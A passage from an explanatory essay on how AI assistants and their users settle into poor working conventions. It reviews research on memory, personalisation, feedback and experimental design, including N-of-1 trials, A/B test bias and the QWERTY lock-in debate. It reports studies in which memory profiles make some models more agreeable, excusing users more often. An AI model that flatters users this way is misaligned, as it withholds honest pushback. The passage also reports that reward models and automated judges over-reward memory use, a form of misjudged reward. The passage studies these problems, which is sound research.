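| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | not significant |

With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro excused the user in about 75% of answers, up from 30% without one. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect the instruction mattered more than the facts in the profile. Two other results support this. Synthetic conversations alone made some models more agreeable, and how well a model understood a student's personality made no detectable difference. So an assistant may become more agreeable without learning anything about what its user wants.

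Political explanations, by contrast, moved closer to a student's own views only when the model could infer those views. In that case, at least, the model was responding to information about the user.

A more agreeable assistant is less likely to question a poor convention. If the analyst asks whether it makes sense to build her report one chart at a time, she needs an assistant that is willing to say no. This extrapolates from the study, which tested personal advice and not working methods. The study also compared different contexts at a single point in time, so it doesn't show agreement building up from session to session. The null result for GPT 5.1 suggests that memory doesn't inevitably make an assistant more agreeable.

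### Personalisation that users don't want

Even accurate memories can make answers worse. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT, one drawing on memories about the person and one without them. When the model was told to use memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memory 38.7% of the time and the one without it 41.9% of the time. When the instructions encouraged as much personal context as possible, those figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The study selected pairs in which memory had made a large difference, so these figures don't describe everyday use.

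Automatic judges favoured answers with memory more often than people did. Among pairs where people had a clear preference, people chose the answer with memory 45% of the time. A language model acting as judge chose it 67% of the time, and a standard reward model, which developers use to score answers in training, chose it 81% of the time. A developer who relied on such scores could repeat the analyst's loop across a whole product rather than a single note, by training an assistant to use its notes more than users want and then taking the high scores as evidence that the training had worked.

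Jiang and colleagues test for over-personalisation. For example, an assistant asked for a hotel shouldn't bring up the user's interest in facial surgery, and it shouldn't steer every answer towards the same hobby. Adding memory had opposite effects on different models. On general questions that didn't need personalisation, GPT-5.5 scored 85.2% with the full history and 77.9% with a written summary, while Gemini-3.5-Flash improved from 75.1% to 78.0%. A designer therefore has to test their particular combination of model and memory.

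### Remedies on the memory side

The largest measured gain comes from revising old notes as soon as new information arrives. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, in which a model checks the notes that the new information might affect, even indirectly. For example, news of a broken leg leads it to check the note about cycling. The model then keeps, replaces or retires each note, or marks the matter as unknown. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's score on STALE from 8.7% to 68.0%.

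Most of that gain came from direct questions and questions built on the old belief, where CUPMem scored between 75% and 91%. On ordinary requests it scored only 32% when the change concerned the same fact and 43% when it concerned a related one, well below Gemini-3.1-pro with no memory system. Conventions mostly show up in ordinary requests, such as the analyst asking for a chart, rather than in questions about what the assistant believes about her. CUPMem also used about two million tokens per episode in a test by Xiong and colleagues, roughly nine times as many as simpler methods.

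Simpler methods can be enough for simple facts. On a test with clear factual updates, *TEPA* (2026) scored 89% when it revoked old memories and 63% when it didn't, but a system that kept only the latest version of each fact also scored 89%. Whatever the method, the revision has to reach the model. *StaleBench* (2026) points out that Graphiti, the open-source engine behind the memory product Zep, marks contradicted facts as invalid but by default still returns them in searches with the valid ones.

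Another approach is to store changes in a user's preferences. *TRANSMEM* (November 2026) records what a user used to prefer, what replaced it, when and why. It beat the best rival system by up to 4.84 percentage points on a test of changing preferences, and did better with these records than with facts alone. With the smaller of two models and long histories, the records added nearly six points when the assistant had to apply preferences to a new situation, had no effect when it gave recommendations, and lowered the score by about three points when the user wanted new ideas. The larger model gained in every category.

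The reason behind a preference might be the most useful thing to record for conventions. If a note records that the analyst wanted small steps because she was new to the assistant, and not just that she likes them, it contains a reason to revisit the preference a year later.

A developer can also have the assistant check its draft before sending it. In a second test in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, a check that paid special attention to changes in preference raised the share of answers that fitted the user's current preferences from 31% to 46%. A general check raised it to 42%, which was most of the improvement.

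Users could correct some errors themselves if they could see the notes. Jain and colleagues suggest showing the memory profile at the top of the chat and indicating which details went into each answer, but they didn't test this. The analyst would at least see why the assistant keeps asking her questions. But asking a model to forget something may not be enough. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), GPT-5.6-Luna scored 84.4% for retaining information but only 26.8% for forgetting it on request when the full history remained in its context. A delete button should remove the text, including any copies in old conversations that the assistant can still read.

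### Accurate memories of a poor convention

All of these remedies are for notes that are wrong or unwelcome. The analyst's assistant might hold any of the following:

- "She likes to approve each step." This was never true. The assistant inferred it from her answers to its questions.
- "She is new to the assistant and wants to see every step." This was true a year ago.
- "She gives short instructions and finishes her report in about thirty exchanges." This is true today.

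Better updating can correct the first note if the analyst ever says or does something that contradicts it, and the second once the assistant takes account of her experience. It can't correct the third, because nothing has changed. The analyst could read that note herself and find nothing to correct, but an assistant that treats it as a guide to what she wants will keep working in small steps.

Better tracking could even make matters worse, because an assistant that predicts her behaviour perfectly will fit the poor convention more closely. Some tests reward this. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tasks, the correct recommendation is the post that the user engaged with soon afterwards. That is a sensible way to measure prediction, but people who are stuck in a poor convention are also easy to predict.

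A developer can make accurate notes less harmful by recording what a user does separately from what she wants. "She gives short instructions, and we have never tried a full brief" is as true as the third note, but it doesn't imply that she has chosen short instructions over a full brief. Somebody has to try the full brief to learn which she would choose.

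## Testing whether a convention is poor, before and after a change

If the analyst writes one full brief and gets a bad draft, she hasn't learned much. It was her first brief, and the assistant was probably still following its old notes about her. A fair test needs several tasks and some preparation:

1. Choose an outcome the user cares about. For the analyst, this could be the total time it takes to get a correct report, including corrections she makes later.
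2. Find a task that she repeats often enough to allow a comparison.
3. Check whether the outcome has stopped improving.
4. Name an alternative that she and the assistant could both carry out, such as a full brief followed by a complete draft.
5. Try it for a run of tasks, with both sides changing, and compare the results with the old routine.
6. Measure again weeks later, to see whether the gain has lasted.

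These steps come from research on skill, experiments on websites and medical trials with single patients. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on people and their AI assistants.

### Choosing the outcome

The choice of outcome can determine whether there seems to be a problem. In the video game Tetris, clearing four lines at once earns 7.5 times as much as clearing four lines one at a time. Gray and colleagues compared programs trained to clear lines with programs trained to score points, in games of 506 pieces. The programs trained to clear lines stopped improving at about 100,000 points, while those trained to score points reached about 200,000. Measured by lines, the first group had almost nothing left to gain, because 506 pieces allow only about 202 lines. Similarly, an assistant trained to get good ratings for each reply could be getting nearly the highest ratings possible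 while a report written with its help takes twice as long as it should.

Whether a convention is poor also depends on the period considered. The program that did best in games of unlimited length scored 92,700 points in a short game, while the best short-game program scored 240,900. Working in small steps might likewise be the best way to produce a single report but a poor way to produce one every month.

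### Why silence and satisfaction are weak evidence

Users rarely tell an assistant how well it is doing. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, of which only 3.89% contained feedback. The paper also reports interviews with 16 people about what they do when a conversation goes wrong. Many repeated the request, started again or accepted a worse answer and fixed it themselves. Several inexperienced users didn't know that they could give feedback. One person said that if a task took seven prompts to get right, they probably wouldn't try it any more. If that person stops bringing the task to the assistant, later logs will contain neither the task nor a complaint about it.

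Suppose users complain in 4% of sessions when their convention is good and in 8% when it is poor. A designer who starts with even odds and then sees ten sessions without a complaint should still put the chance of a poor convention at about 40%.

Satisfaction ratings can also miss large changes. In a second study, Sharma and colleagues had 20 people complete one writing task with ChatGPT and another with a version that let them comment on particular passages and helped them refine their requests. The share of feedback messages that said specifically what to change rose from 66% to 91%. But average productivity ratings were nearly the same (3.65 out of 5 with the new version and 3.63 with ChatGPT), as were ratings of the output. Sharma and colleagues think the extra effort offset the benefits. It is also possible that the texts were no better, since nobody graded them independently.

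Ratings often apply to single responses rather than to the convention behind them, so the analyst could sincerely approve of thirty replies in a row and still be using a poor convention. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with AI features. Eight had no way of giving feedback, and the others mostly asked about single responses and much less often about the whole chat. When Frik and colleagues tested a prototype with 13 eBay users, people disagreed about whether the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons referred to the latest output or to the feature as a whole.

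Feedback is still useful when users give it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had two models revise faulty answers with and without feedback. On answers the researchers had deliberately corrupted, feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%. With feedback from real conversations, the rate rose from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. However, the automatic check of these repairs agreed poorly with a human annotator.

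A language model then compared the revisions. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the corrupted answer, the judge picked that revision 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller. So letting an automatic judge decide which convention produces better reports would be unwise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also set aside about half of the real feedback because it reflected individual users' wishes, such as for a vegan recipe. A designer looking for one user's poor conventions might learn more from that half.

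### Plateau or ceiling

Gray and colleagues look for changes of method in several measures of one player's performance by comparing each measure's slope over every run of five games with its slope over all of that player's games. In one stretch of 24 games, a *Space Fortress* player's total score fluctuated wildly before the number of fortresses destroyed reached a peak. The player had invented a strategy that the researchers hadn't known was possible, even though they had programmed that version of the game. A designer who looked only at the total score might have mistaken the fluctuations for a period of poor play.

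A monthly report provides little data for this method, since a year of reports contains only eight overlapping runs of five. A daily task provides as much in under three weeks. Gray and colleagues admit that their techniques are not yet both intuitive and automatic enough, so a designer would still have to examine individual cases.

A flat line could be either a plateau or a true ceiling. Model upgrades can help tell which, because a better tool raises the ceiling. If a new model speeds up most people who produce similar reports but not the analyst, she may have been at her ceiling with the old model and be on a plateau now. But her reports might be harder, so the comparison has to account for difficulty.

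The faster users may also provide the alternative to test. The analyst should have the time and information to carry it out, and the assistant should be able to respond to it reliably. It's better to test one promising alternative than to try everything. If four alternatives are all no better than the old routine, testing each separately at the 5% level gives about a 19% chance of finding at least one false difference.

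### Why ordinary A/B tests favour the existing convention

Companies usually test a new version of a product with an A/B test, giving it to a random group of users while the rest keep the old version. At an equilibrium, neither side gains by changing alone, so a test that changes only the product tends to favour the existing convention even when a better one is available.

Suppose a company tests an assistant that always does the whole task. Users still send short instructions, so the score falls from 3 to 0 and the company rejects the new version. It then tests a tutorial that teaches users to write full briefs, while the assistant keeps working in small steps. The score falls from 3 to 1, so the company rejects the tutorial too. It never tests the two changes together, which would score 5.

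The result depends on how people already behave. When 10% of messages are full briefs, the new version averages 0.5 and the old version 2.8. The new version does better only when more than 3/7 of messages are full briefs, the threshold worked out earlier. The company could look separately at people who already write full briefs, among whom the new version scores 5 and the old version 1. But these people may differ from other users in other ways.

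A flexible assistant could do the whole task only when it gets a full brief. This would do no harm, but users who never write a full brief wouldn't notice the difference, so the test would find no effect.

A longer test would give people time to adapt, but it might have to be very long. In the earlier example of fictitious play, the new assistant scores 0 for nine sessions before the user writes a full brief. Its average score doesn't overtake the old version's until the twenty-third session, which would take almost two years to reach if the report is monthly.

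Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe a related bias on platforms that recommend content. They define it as

Bias(ρ) = τₑₓₚ(ρ) − τ*

where ρ is the share of users who get the new version, τₑₓₚ is the effect in the experiment, and τ* is the effect once everyone has the new version and the whole system has adapted. When ρ is small, the bias often favours the old version, because people's behaviour and the training data still fit it. In one case, a new format for thumbnail images made no significant difference in tests before launch but was followed by gains afterwards. Creators may have redesigned their images to suit it. Zheng and Zhao don't give the size of the gains, and other things may have changed after the launch, so this is suggestive evidence rather than proof.

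They recommend increasing the share to half of all users and checking whether the effect grows. This could help if an assistant learns from everyone's data, but not with the analyst's own convention, which depends on how she and her assistant have adapted to each other. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) points out another problem, which is that a short test uses the population of users that the existing system has produced. People who disliked working in small steps may have left already.

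A convention can still be poor after a series of successful tests that each change only one side's behavior. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the Climb Game, in which two software agents improve their choices one at a time and stop at an equilibrium although a better one exists. A company could similarly keep improving the assistant's questions without discovering that users would prefer a complete draft with no questions.

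### Changing both sides together

The remedy is for the person and the assistant to change their behavior together for several tasks in a row. *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues for the same approach with software agents, which need to explore combinations of actions when an action helps only if both agents take it. Each task done the new way is a probe, a deliberate, limited departure from the current convention to learn whether another would work better.

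The assistant should ask the user before starting the probe, because it takes her time and needs her cooperation. It could suggest that she write full briefs for her next few reports and promise complete drafts in return. It could also explain how they will compare the results and tell her that she can stop at any time. Some medical trials give participants even more control. In the PREEMPT trial, described in *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials*, people with chronic pain chose which two treatments to compare and how long to spend on each.

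A joint probe can show that the new combination is better, but not whether both changes were necessary. If only the user needed to change, the old pattern was a habit, not a convention. A company with many willing users could find out by randomly assigning them to all four combinations in the briefing game. When the assistant does the whole task, the score rises by 4 with full briefs and falls by 3 with short instructions. This reversal is strong evidence that the two sides have to change together. Some users have to work in the mismatched combinations, so the company should keep those trials short and avoid important tasks.

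### How many tasks a probe needs

Suppose a different user writes a customer summary every working day, and a new routine might save three minutes per summary. The time varies from one summary to the next with a standard deviation of four minutes. The number of tasks needed under each routine is

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

where σ is the standard deviation and δ the gain to detect. The 1.96 is for a two-sided test with a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size. Here *n* is 2 × 7.84 × 16/9, or about 28 tasks under each routine. That makes 56 tasks in all, or about eleven weeks.

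The user may not want to do half her work in an unfamiliar way. If only one task in ten is a probe, she needs about 16 probes and 144 ordinary tasks. She does fewer tasks in the new way than with an even split, but the test takes about 32 weeks.

Percha, Baskerville and colleagues (2019) got similar numbers in *Designing Robust N-of-1 Studies for Precision Medicine*, where they simulated N-of-1 trials, which compare treatments within one patient. They needed about 35 measurements per treatment to detect a difference of 0.7 standard deviations and 26 to detect 0.8; the gain in the example is 0.75. They assumed that treatments worked immediately and that nothing except measurement error varied, so real trials would need more.

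At one report a month, the analyst would need almost five years to complete 56 tasks. But a full brief could cut her time per report from 30 minutes to 15. If her times have a standard deviation of eight minutes, about six reports under each routine would be enough to detect a difference that large, allowing for the small sample. A designer should therefore look for large gains in rare tasks and test for small gains only in frequent ones.

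### Unfamiliarity and correlated tasks

The first few probes mostly measure how unfamiliar the new routine is. Suppose the routine saves three minutes once the user has learned it, but she loses six minutes to unfamiliarity on the first probe, and that loss halves with each later probe. Her average saving is then 2.25 minutes over 16 probes, but only 0.2 minutes over the first four. A designer who stopped after four would wrongly conclude that the new routine made almost no difference.

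The designer can leave out a few practice tasks if they decide how many before seeing the results. Doing the probes back to back also helps. With nine ordinary tasks between probes, the user may forget what she learned and the assistant may return to its old way of working.

Unfortunately, a run makes the tasks less independent, because one difficult customer or busy week can affect several summaries. If the correlation between neighbouring tasks is 0.3 and fades steadily with distance, 28 tasks in one long run give about as much information as 15 independent ones (28 × 0.7/1.3). The user would need about 52 tasks under each routine to compensate. *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* (De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which about 84% of published trials ignored this correlation. Ignoring it can hide a real effect or produce a false one.

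### Blocks, washout and carry-over

N-of-1 trials deal with slow changes over time by using blocks that each include a period on every treatment. For the customer summaries, two blocks could each have 14 summaries under the old routine and 14 under the new one, with a few practice tasks before each new-routine period.

The periods need to be long enough for the user to get good at writing a full brief. Percha and colleagues studied a similar problem by simulating trials of two blood pressure drugs, one of which was better by 10 points but took longer to work. With two-day periods, the average estimate favoured the worse drug by 1.5 points. With thirty-day periods, it favoured the better one by 10.2. The order also affected the average estimate, which favoured the better drug by about 6 points when the trial started with it and by 12 when the trial started with the other. In a trial lasting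 120 days, two to four blocks worked best. A single block left the estimate vulnerable to changes in the patient's health, while more than four gave the slower drug too little time to work.

Earlier periods can also affect later ones. Doctors may leave a washout period between treatments so that the effects of the first can fade, but *Principled analysis of crossover designs* (2025) warns that some effects may survive a washout when people learn and adapt. For example, a user who learned to state the audience and deadline while writing briefs may keep doing so when she returns to short instructions. This improves the old routine, so the new one looks less beneficial than it is. Washout is easier for the assistant, because the designer can keep its notes from the two routines separate.

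*Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) includes a simulation that shows how large the error can be. The treatment raises the outcome by 1 in its first period and by 3.5 if the previous period was also treated. An untreated period after a treated one still gains 0.5. If each period's condition is chosen at random, comparing all treated with all untreated periods gives an effect of 2. Comparing only periods that had the same condition as the period before gives 3.5, the effect of staying with the treatment.

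If carry-over is unavoidable, the designer should say how much of it would change the conclusion, as *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (2026) recommends. Suppose the new routine appears to save three minutes. If carry-over could plausibly account for at most one minute, the new routine is still better, but if it could account for four, the test doesn't show which routine is better.

When a skill won't wear off, it may be better not to switch back. *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions* describes a design with staggered starts. For example, one person starts the new method after five days, another after seven and another after nine. If each person improves only after starting, a model update or an easier month is unlikely to explain the improvement.

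One user is rarely enough to make this convincing. *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research* gives an example with 14 possible schedules, 11 of which would have produced a larger effect than the one the researchers had randomly chosen, so the *p*-value was 11/14, or 0.79. With 14 schedules, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/14, about 0.07, so a test on one user can't reach the usual 5% level, but a test on two users with independently chosen schedules can.

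Practice and fatigue can also distort a before-and-after comparison. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered questions alone before working with AI, but some worked alone twice first. They did slightly worse the second time, apparently because of fatigue, so the simple comparison somewhat underestimated the benefit of AI. A designer could similarly keep some users on the old routine for the whole trial. If the tasks differ, varying which routine goes with which task also helps. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) did this by randomly assigning programmers to four sequences, which balanced the order of both conditions and tasks.

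### Pooling similar users

Many users will never have enough tasks for a test of their own. A designer can combine their results with those of people who do similar work, using a statistical method called shrinkage. *From concepts, theory, and evidence of heterogeneity of treatment effects* explains that each person's estimate is a weighted average of their own result and the group's, with more weight on whichever is more precise.

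Suppose a user saved five minutes per task in her own trial, with a standard error of two minutes. Similar users save two minutes on average, and the true savings vary between them with a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes. Her own result then gets a weight of

(1/2²) / (1/2² + 1/1.5²) = 0.36

and her combined estimate is 0.36 × 5 + 0.64 × 2, or about 3.1 minutes.

The weak point is the choice of similar users. People who volunteer for a trial of full briefs may already like planning, which would make the combined estimate too optimistic for someone who doesn't. If the group splits into two clusters, users who gain and users who lose, the average describes neither, and the designer should look for what separates them.

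### Whether the gain lasts

An early gain can come from novelty or even confusion. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button on its news page with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the one next to it by 27%, but these gains were misleading. The difference in clicks on the button shrank rapidly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe that people had been clicking because they expected the old page and wondered what was broken. Microsoft ended the experiment early. A benefit can also grow as people get used to a change.

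The users who stay longest in an experiment are often the keenest, so following only them can give a false trend. Sadeghi and colleagues describe a better comparison, in which a third group gets the new version later. If the first group has had full briefs for two months and the third group starts now, the difference between them this week is the effect of experience, because both groups face the same season and the same model. Sadeghi and colleagues also propose a method that needs no third group and compares how the gap between the old and new versions changes over time. This method detects learning more easily, but seasonal effects can distort its results.

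To measure relapse, the designer should count the share of suitable tasks that the pair still does in the new way. The count should leave out small requests, because a short instruction is the right choice for them. Busy weeks should be counted separately, because the touch typists relapsed once they had documents to produce. The designer should also record whether the user or the assistant relapsed. If the user sends a full brief and the assistant replies with a question about the first chart, the assistant's notes or a new version of the model may be the cause.

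Ten tasks without a relapse are not very reassuring. A user who relapses on one task in four still has about a 6% chance of completing ten without a relapse. The designer should therefore check again after a few months and after any major model update.

### Unaided performance and trust

A faster routine may leave the user less able to work without the assistant. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 349 people did eleven fraction problems with GPT-5 available and then three without it, while 318 others did all fourteen without AI. Assistance made people less persistent and worse at solving the problems on their own. The group without AI had a sidebar of worked solutions that disappeared at the same point, so losing a sidebar can't explain the difference.

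A test of a convention should compare two ways of using the assistant. A designer could give users a short unaided task before the change and another some weeks afterwards. The unaided task should closely resemble the assisted one, as it did in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026). It should also test a skill the user wants to keep. The analyst may not mind forgetting how to format a chart, but she probably still wants to be able to spot impossible sales figures.

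Trust needs a similar check, because she has fewer chances to notice a mistake in one complete draft than in thirty small steps. With her consent, the designer could plant errors in a few practice drafts before and after the change and count how many she catches. If she says she trusts the assistant more but catches fewer errors, the new routine may have made her complacent. The designer can't learn much about one person from a few planted errors, so this test works better for a group.

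### How the tests go wrong

Each test can find a problem that isn't there or miss one that is. The last column lists signs a designer could look for.

| Test | False alarm | Missed problem | How the error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints and ratings | The user is annoyed about something else, such as slow replies | She has never seen a better routine | Ratings don't change when tasks take much longer |
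| Plateau analysis | Her tasks get harder as she improves | Slow gains from practice hide a poor method | She is still improving on tasks of equal difficulty, or similar users are far ahead |
| One-sided A/B test | Confused users click more | The gain needs both sides to change | The effect fades, or reverses among people who already work the new way |
| Joint probe | She works harder because she knows it is a trial | She has had too little practice | The gain disappears when reminders stop, or is still growing at the last probe |
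| Follow-up | An unusually busy month looks like relapse | Users who disliked the new routine have left | The old routine slowed down too, or few of the original users remain |

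## Deciding whether a change is worth its cost

The analyst may be right to keep her short instructions even if a test shows that full briefs would work better. Learning the new routine takes time, and she may not have enough reports ahead of her to recover that time. Economists have argued about the same problem since the 1980s, with the typewriter keyboard as their main example.

### The QWERTY dispute

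David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, made the keyboard the standard example of lock-in. The layout dates from the early 1870s, when its inventors were trying to stop the metal typebars of an early machine from jamming. By the 1890s better machines were removing that reason for it, but the industry standardised on QWERTY anyway. David gives three causes:

- Machines and typists had to match, so employers wanted the keyboard that typists knew, and typists learned the keyboard that employers had.
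- Each new QWERTY typist or machine made the layout more attractive to the next buyer or learner.
- Typists couldn't easily retrain.

Retraining typists was becoming more expensive while changing the machines was becoming cheaper, so manufacturers fitted their machines to the typists' habits. An assistant adapts to its user in much the same way when it learns to work in small steps because the user sends short instructions.

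*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives the general theory. In its model, people arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, each of which becomes more valuable as more people use it. Eventually, every newcomer chooses the same technology, whatever they would naturally prefer. In one example, technology A is worth 10 to the first person and technology B is worth 4, so that person chooses A. Everyone afterwards does the same, although B would be better if enough people used it.

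Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that this had happened to the keyboard. David had relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which seemed to show that faster typing on a rival layout patented by August Dvorak repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. According to their article *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), Dvorak had apparently run the experiment himself, and the Navy report measured the two groups differently, which cut the QWERTY typists' measured improvement by almost half. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative.

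Critics weakened the argument that QWERTY was a costly mistake, and David's 1999 reply did not restore it. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue that the layout was close to the best possible for the first machine that used it. Neighbouring typebars were prone to jam when used in succession. In a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain, this would happen 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. They also think that other layouts now offer a minor improvement at best, but their comparison is weak evidence for that because it only counts how often a typist would alternate hands on ten common letter pairs and five common triplets.

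They also point out that computer users can rearrange their keys in software but hardly ever change the basic layout. This is weaker evidence for QWERTY than it looks, because a typist who no longer has to find a matching machine still has to retrain her fingers. Similarly, a perfectly flexible assistant would let the analyst switch whenever she wanted, but it wouldn't make learning to write a good brief any easier.

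### When a bad outcome is an error

A routine shaped by history isn't necessarily a mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) distinguishes three degrees of path dependence.

| Degree | What it means | Example from the analyst's work |
|---|---|---|
| First | History decided the outcome, but no alternative would have been better | She and the assistant call the report "the monthly", and another name would have done as well |
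| Second | An alternative turned out to be better, but nobody could have known at the time | She chose short instructions because the model she had then failed at anything longer |
| Third | A better alternative is or was known, and worth the cost of reaching it | The current model handles full briefs, its developer knows this, and she would soon recover the time spent learning |

Only third-degree path dependence is an error. Liebowitz and Margolis use the term when a feasible improvement exists now or existed in the past, but a designer can only make improvements that are still feasible. If the analyst should have switched two years ago but is about to change jobs, her routine was a mistake that is no longer worth fixing. A routine that was sensible when she adopted it can also become an error when a better model arrives.

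Liebowitz and Margolis count the trouble of arranging a change among its costs. This is reasonable, but it could make any routine look efficient, because we can always suppose that some hidden cost explains why people kept it. A designer should therefore estimate the costs directly and not infer them from the fact that nobody has changed. For a person and an assistant, arranging a change is usually easy. Millions of video recorder owners would have had to coordinate to change formats, while the analyst and her assistant could agree on full briefs in one conversation. After that, they would mostly need time to learn the new routine.

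They also argue that markets tend to escape bad standards because whoever sees a better one can profit by paying people to adopt it early. In Arthur's example, the owner of technology B could subsidise its first users and earn the money back later. With the analyst's assistant, only the developer is in that position, and the developer may not know how she works and may earn nothing by saving her fifteen minutes a month.

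### Laboratory markets with a head start

*The Quest for QWERTY* (Hossain and Morgan, 2009) tested in a laboratory whether a head start is enough to cause lock-in. Eighty people played in groups of four, choosing in each round which of two trading platforms to join. In most of the markets, only the worse platform was available for the first third of the game. According to HKUST (2010), Hossain's university, the groups always converged on one platform, and it was never the worse one. A better platform that charged more took longer to catch on, but it had 90% of the market after four rounds. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes the total as no cases of lock-in in sixty markets.

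The players had a reason to stay on the worse platform. In one of the games, each player earned 7 points a round if all four were on the worse platform and 9 if all four were on the better one, but a player who moved alone earned only 1. In *Platform Selection in the Lab*, Heggedal and Helland (2014) repeated the experiment with similar results, then changed one payoff. A player on the worse platform now earned 19 instead of 8 if both players of the opposite type were there and the other player of her own type was not. Once everyone was on the better platform, there was still no reason for anyone to leave it. But in markets where the worse platform had come first, the better one's share was below 30% over the last ten rounds.

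Even so, the groups didn't get stuck on the worse platform, because they failed to settle on either one. In the final games, 27% of players changed their choice from one round to the next, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. History had some effect, since people were about 10 percentage points less likely to choose the better platform when the worse one had come first.

These experiments are good evidence that a head start alone rarely keeps people in a poor convention when they know the payoff from each option and can switch without losing anything. The analyst, by contrast, has never seen what a full brief would get her, and her first few will probably be slow. A designer who suspects lock-in should therefore be able to say what is causing it, and be suspicious of an explanation based only on the old routine having come first.

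### The performance dip

*Dips and Ceilings* (Joey Scarr and colleagues, 2011), a paper about how people become expert users of software, describes how people slow down when they first switch to a new method. They may later become faster than their old method allowed. Switching is worthwhile if they work at the higher speed long enough to make up for the time they lost. But whether they try the new method depends on how large they *expect* the slowdown and the gain to be. Andy Cockburn and colleagues reviewed related work in 2014.

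Some of the clearest measurements come from typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout, as Reason reports them.

| Study | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 83 hours | 14 typists went from 32 to 56 words a minute |
| General Services Administration, 1956 | Over 100 hours | 10 typists regained their old speed |
| Western Electric, 1973 | 104 hours | 6 typists were 2.6% faster than before |
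| Oregon State University, 1978 | 100 hours | Typists reached 97.6% of their old speed |

The Navy result is the outlier, and its typists were unusually slow to begin with. If the Western Electric figure is right and a typist did no other work during the training hours, she would need about 4,000 hours at the new speed to make up the 104 hours she lost (104 ÷ 0.026), or about two years of full-time typing.

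The 1956 study also compared the retrained typists with ten QWERTY typists of similar skill. Once the retrained typists had regained their old speeds, both groups trained in parallel, the retrained typists on the new keyboard and the others on QWERTY. The QWERTY typists improved faster. The groups were small, but a new method should still have to beat what the person could achieve by putting the same effort into the old one. The analyst, for example, might save several minutes just by asking for all her charts in one message.

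Switching to a new keyboard is probably close to the worst case for relearning, because it changes nearly every movement a typist makes. The analyst already knows what her report should contain, so her performance should recover in much less than a hundred hours, though nobody seems to have measured this for people learning to brief an assistant.

### Working out the break-even point

Suppose a task takes a user 10 minutes with the old method. The new method takes 14 minutes for the first 15 tasks and 7 minutes after that. She loses 60 minutes over the first 15 tasks and then saves 3 minutes on each task, so she needs 20 more tasks to recover the lost time. If she has fewer than 35 tasks ahead of her, she should stay with the old method.

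In general, if the dip lasts *d* tasks and costs *c* extra minutes on each, and the new method then saves *g* minutes per task, the break-even point is

*d* × (1 + *c*/*g*)

Here that is 15 × (1 + 4/3) = 35. A daily task reaches 35 in seven working weeks, but a monthly one takes almost three years, and by then the developer will have replaced the model, probably more than once. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* gives the economist's version of the condition, in which later savings count for less than earlier ones. With AI assistants, the risk that the savings stop is likely to matter more than this discount.

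A large gain can still justify changing a rare task. A full brief would save the analyst 15 minutes a report. If each of her first three briefs took 20 minutes longer than her old routine, she would lose the same 60 minutes but recover them over the next four reports, by the seventh month.

The gain is rarely certain, and the number of tasks she needs depends heavily on the kind of uncertainty. The table uses the figures from the first example and changes one assumption at a time.

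| Assumption | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| The gain is certain | 35 |
| There is an even chance of no gain, and she finds out after 15 tasks | 55 |
| There is an even chance of no gain, and she finds out after 5 tasks if so | 42 |
| A simple shortcut would cut the old method to 9 minutes at once | 53 |
| Half of the dip comes from the assistant's old notes, and the designer removes them | 25 |
| The work might end after any task | 27 on average |

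With an even chance of no gain, she expects to save only 1.5 minutes on each later task, so she needs 40 tasks instead of 20 to recover the hour. This assumes she can return to the old method if the new one fails, which limits her loss to 60 minutes however bad the new method turns out to be. If she finds out after five tasks that it has failed, she loses only 20 minutes. But early results mostly reflect unfamiliarity, so a safer reason to stop early is a problem that practice won't fix, such as the assistant being unable to read one of her data files.

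In the last row, uncertainty about how long the work will last lowers the number of tasks she needs. This is because she loses less than an hour if the work ends early, since the dip ends with it, while the savings have no limit if the work continues. Switching is worthwhile on average if each task has less than about a 3.7% chance of being the last.

The designer has the most control over the part of the dip that the assistant causes. A user needs practice to write good briefs, but an assistant that keeps asking about the first chart because of an old note wastes her time needlessly. Removing that note before she starts could reduce the dip more than a tutorial would.

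### Who judges what is better

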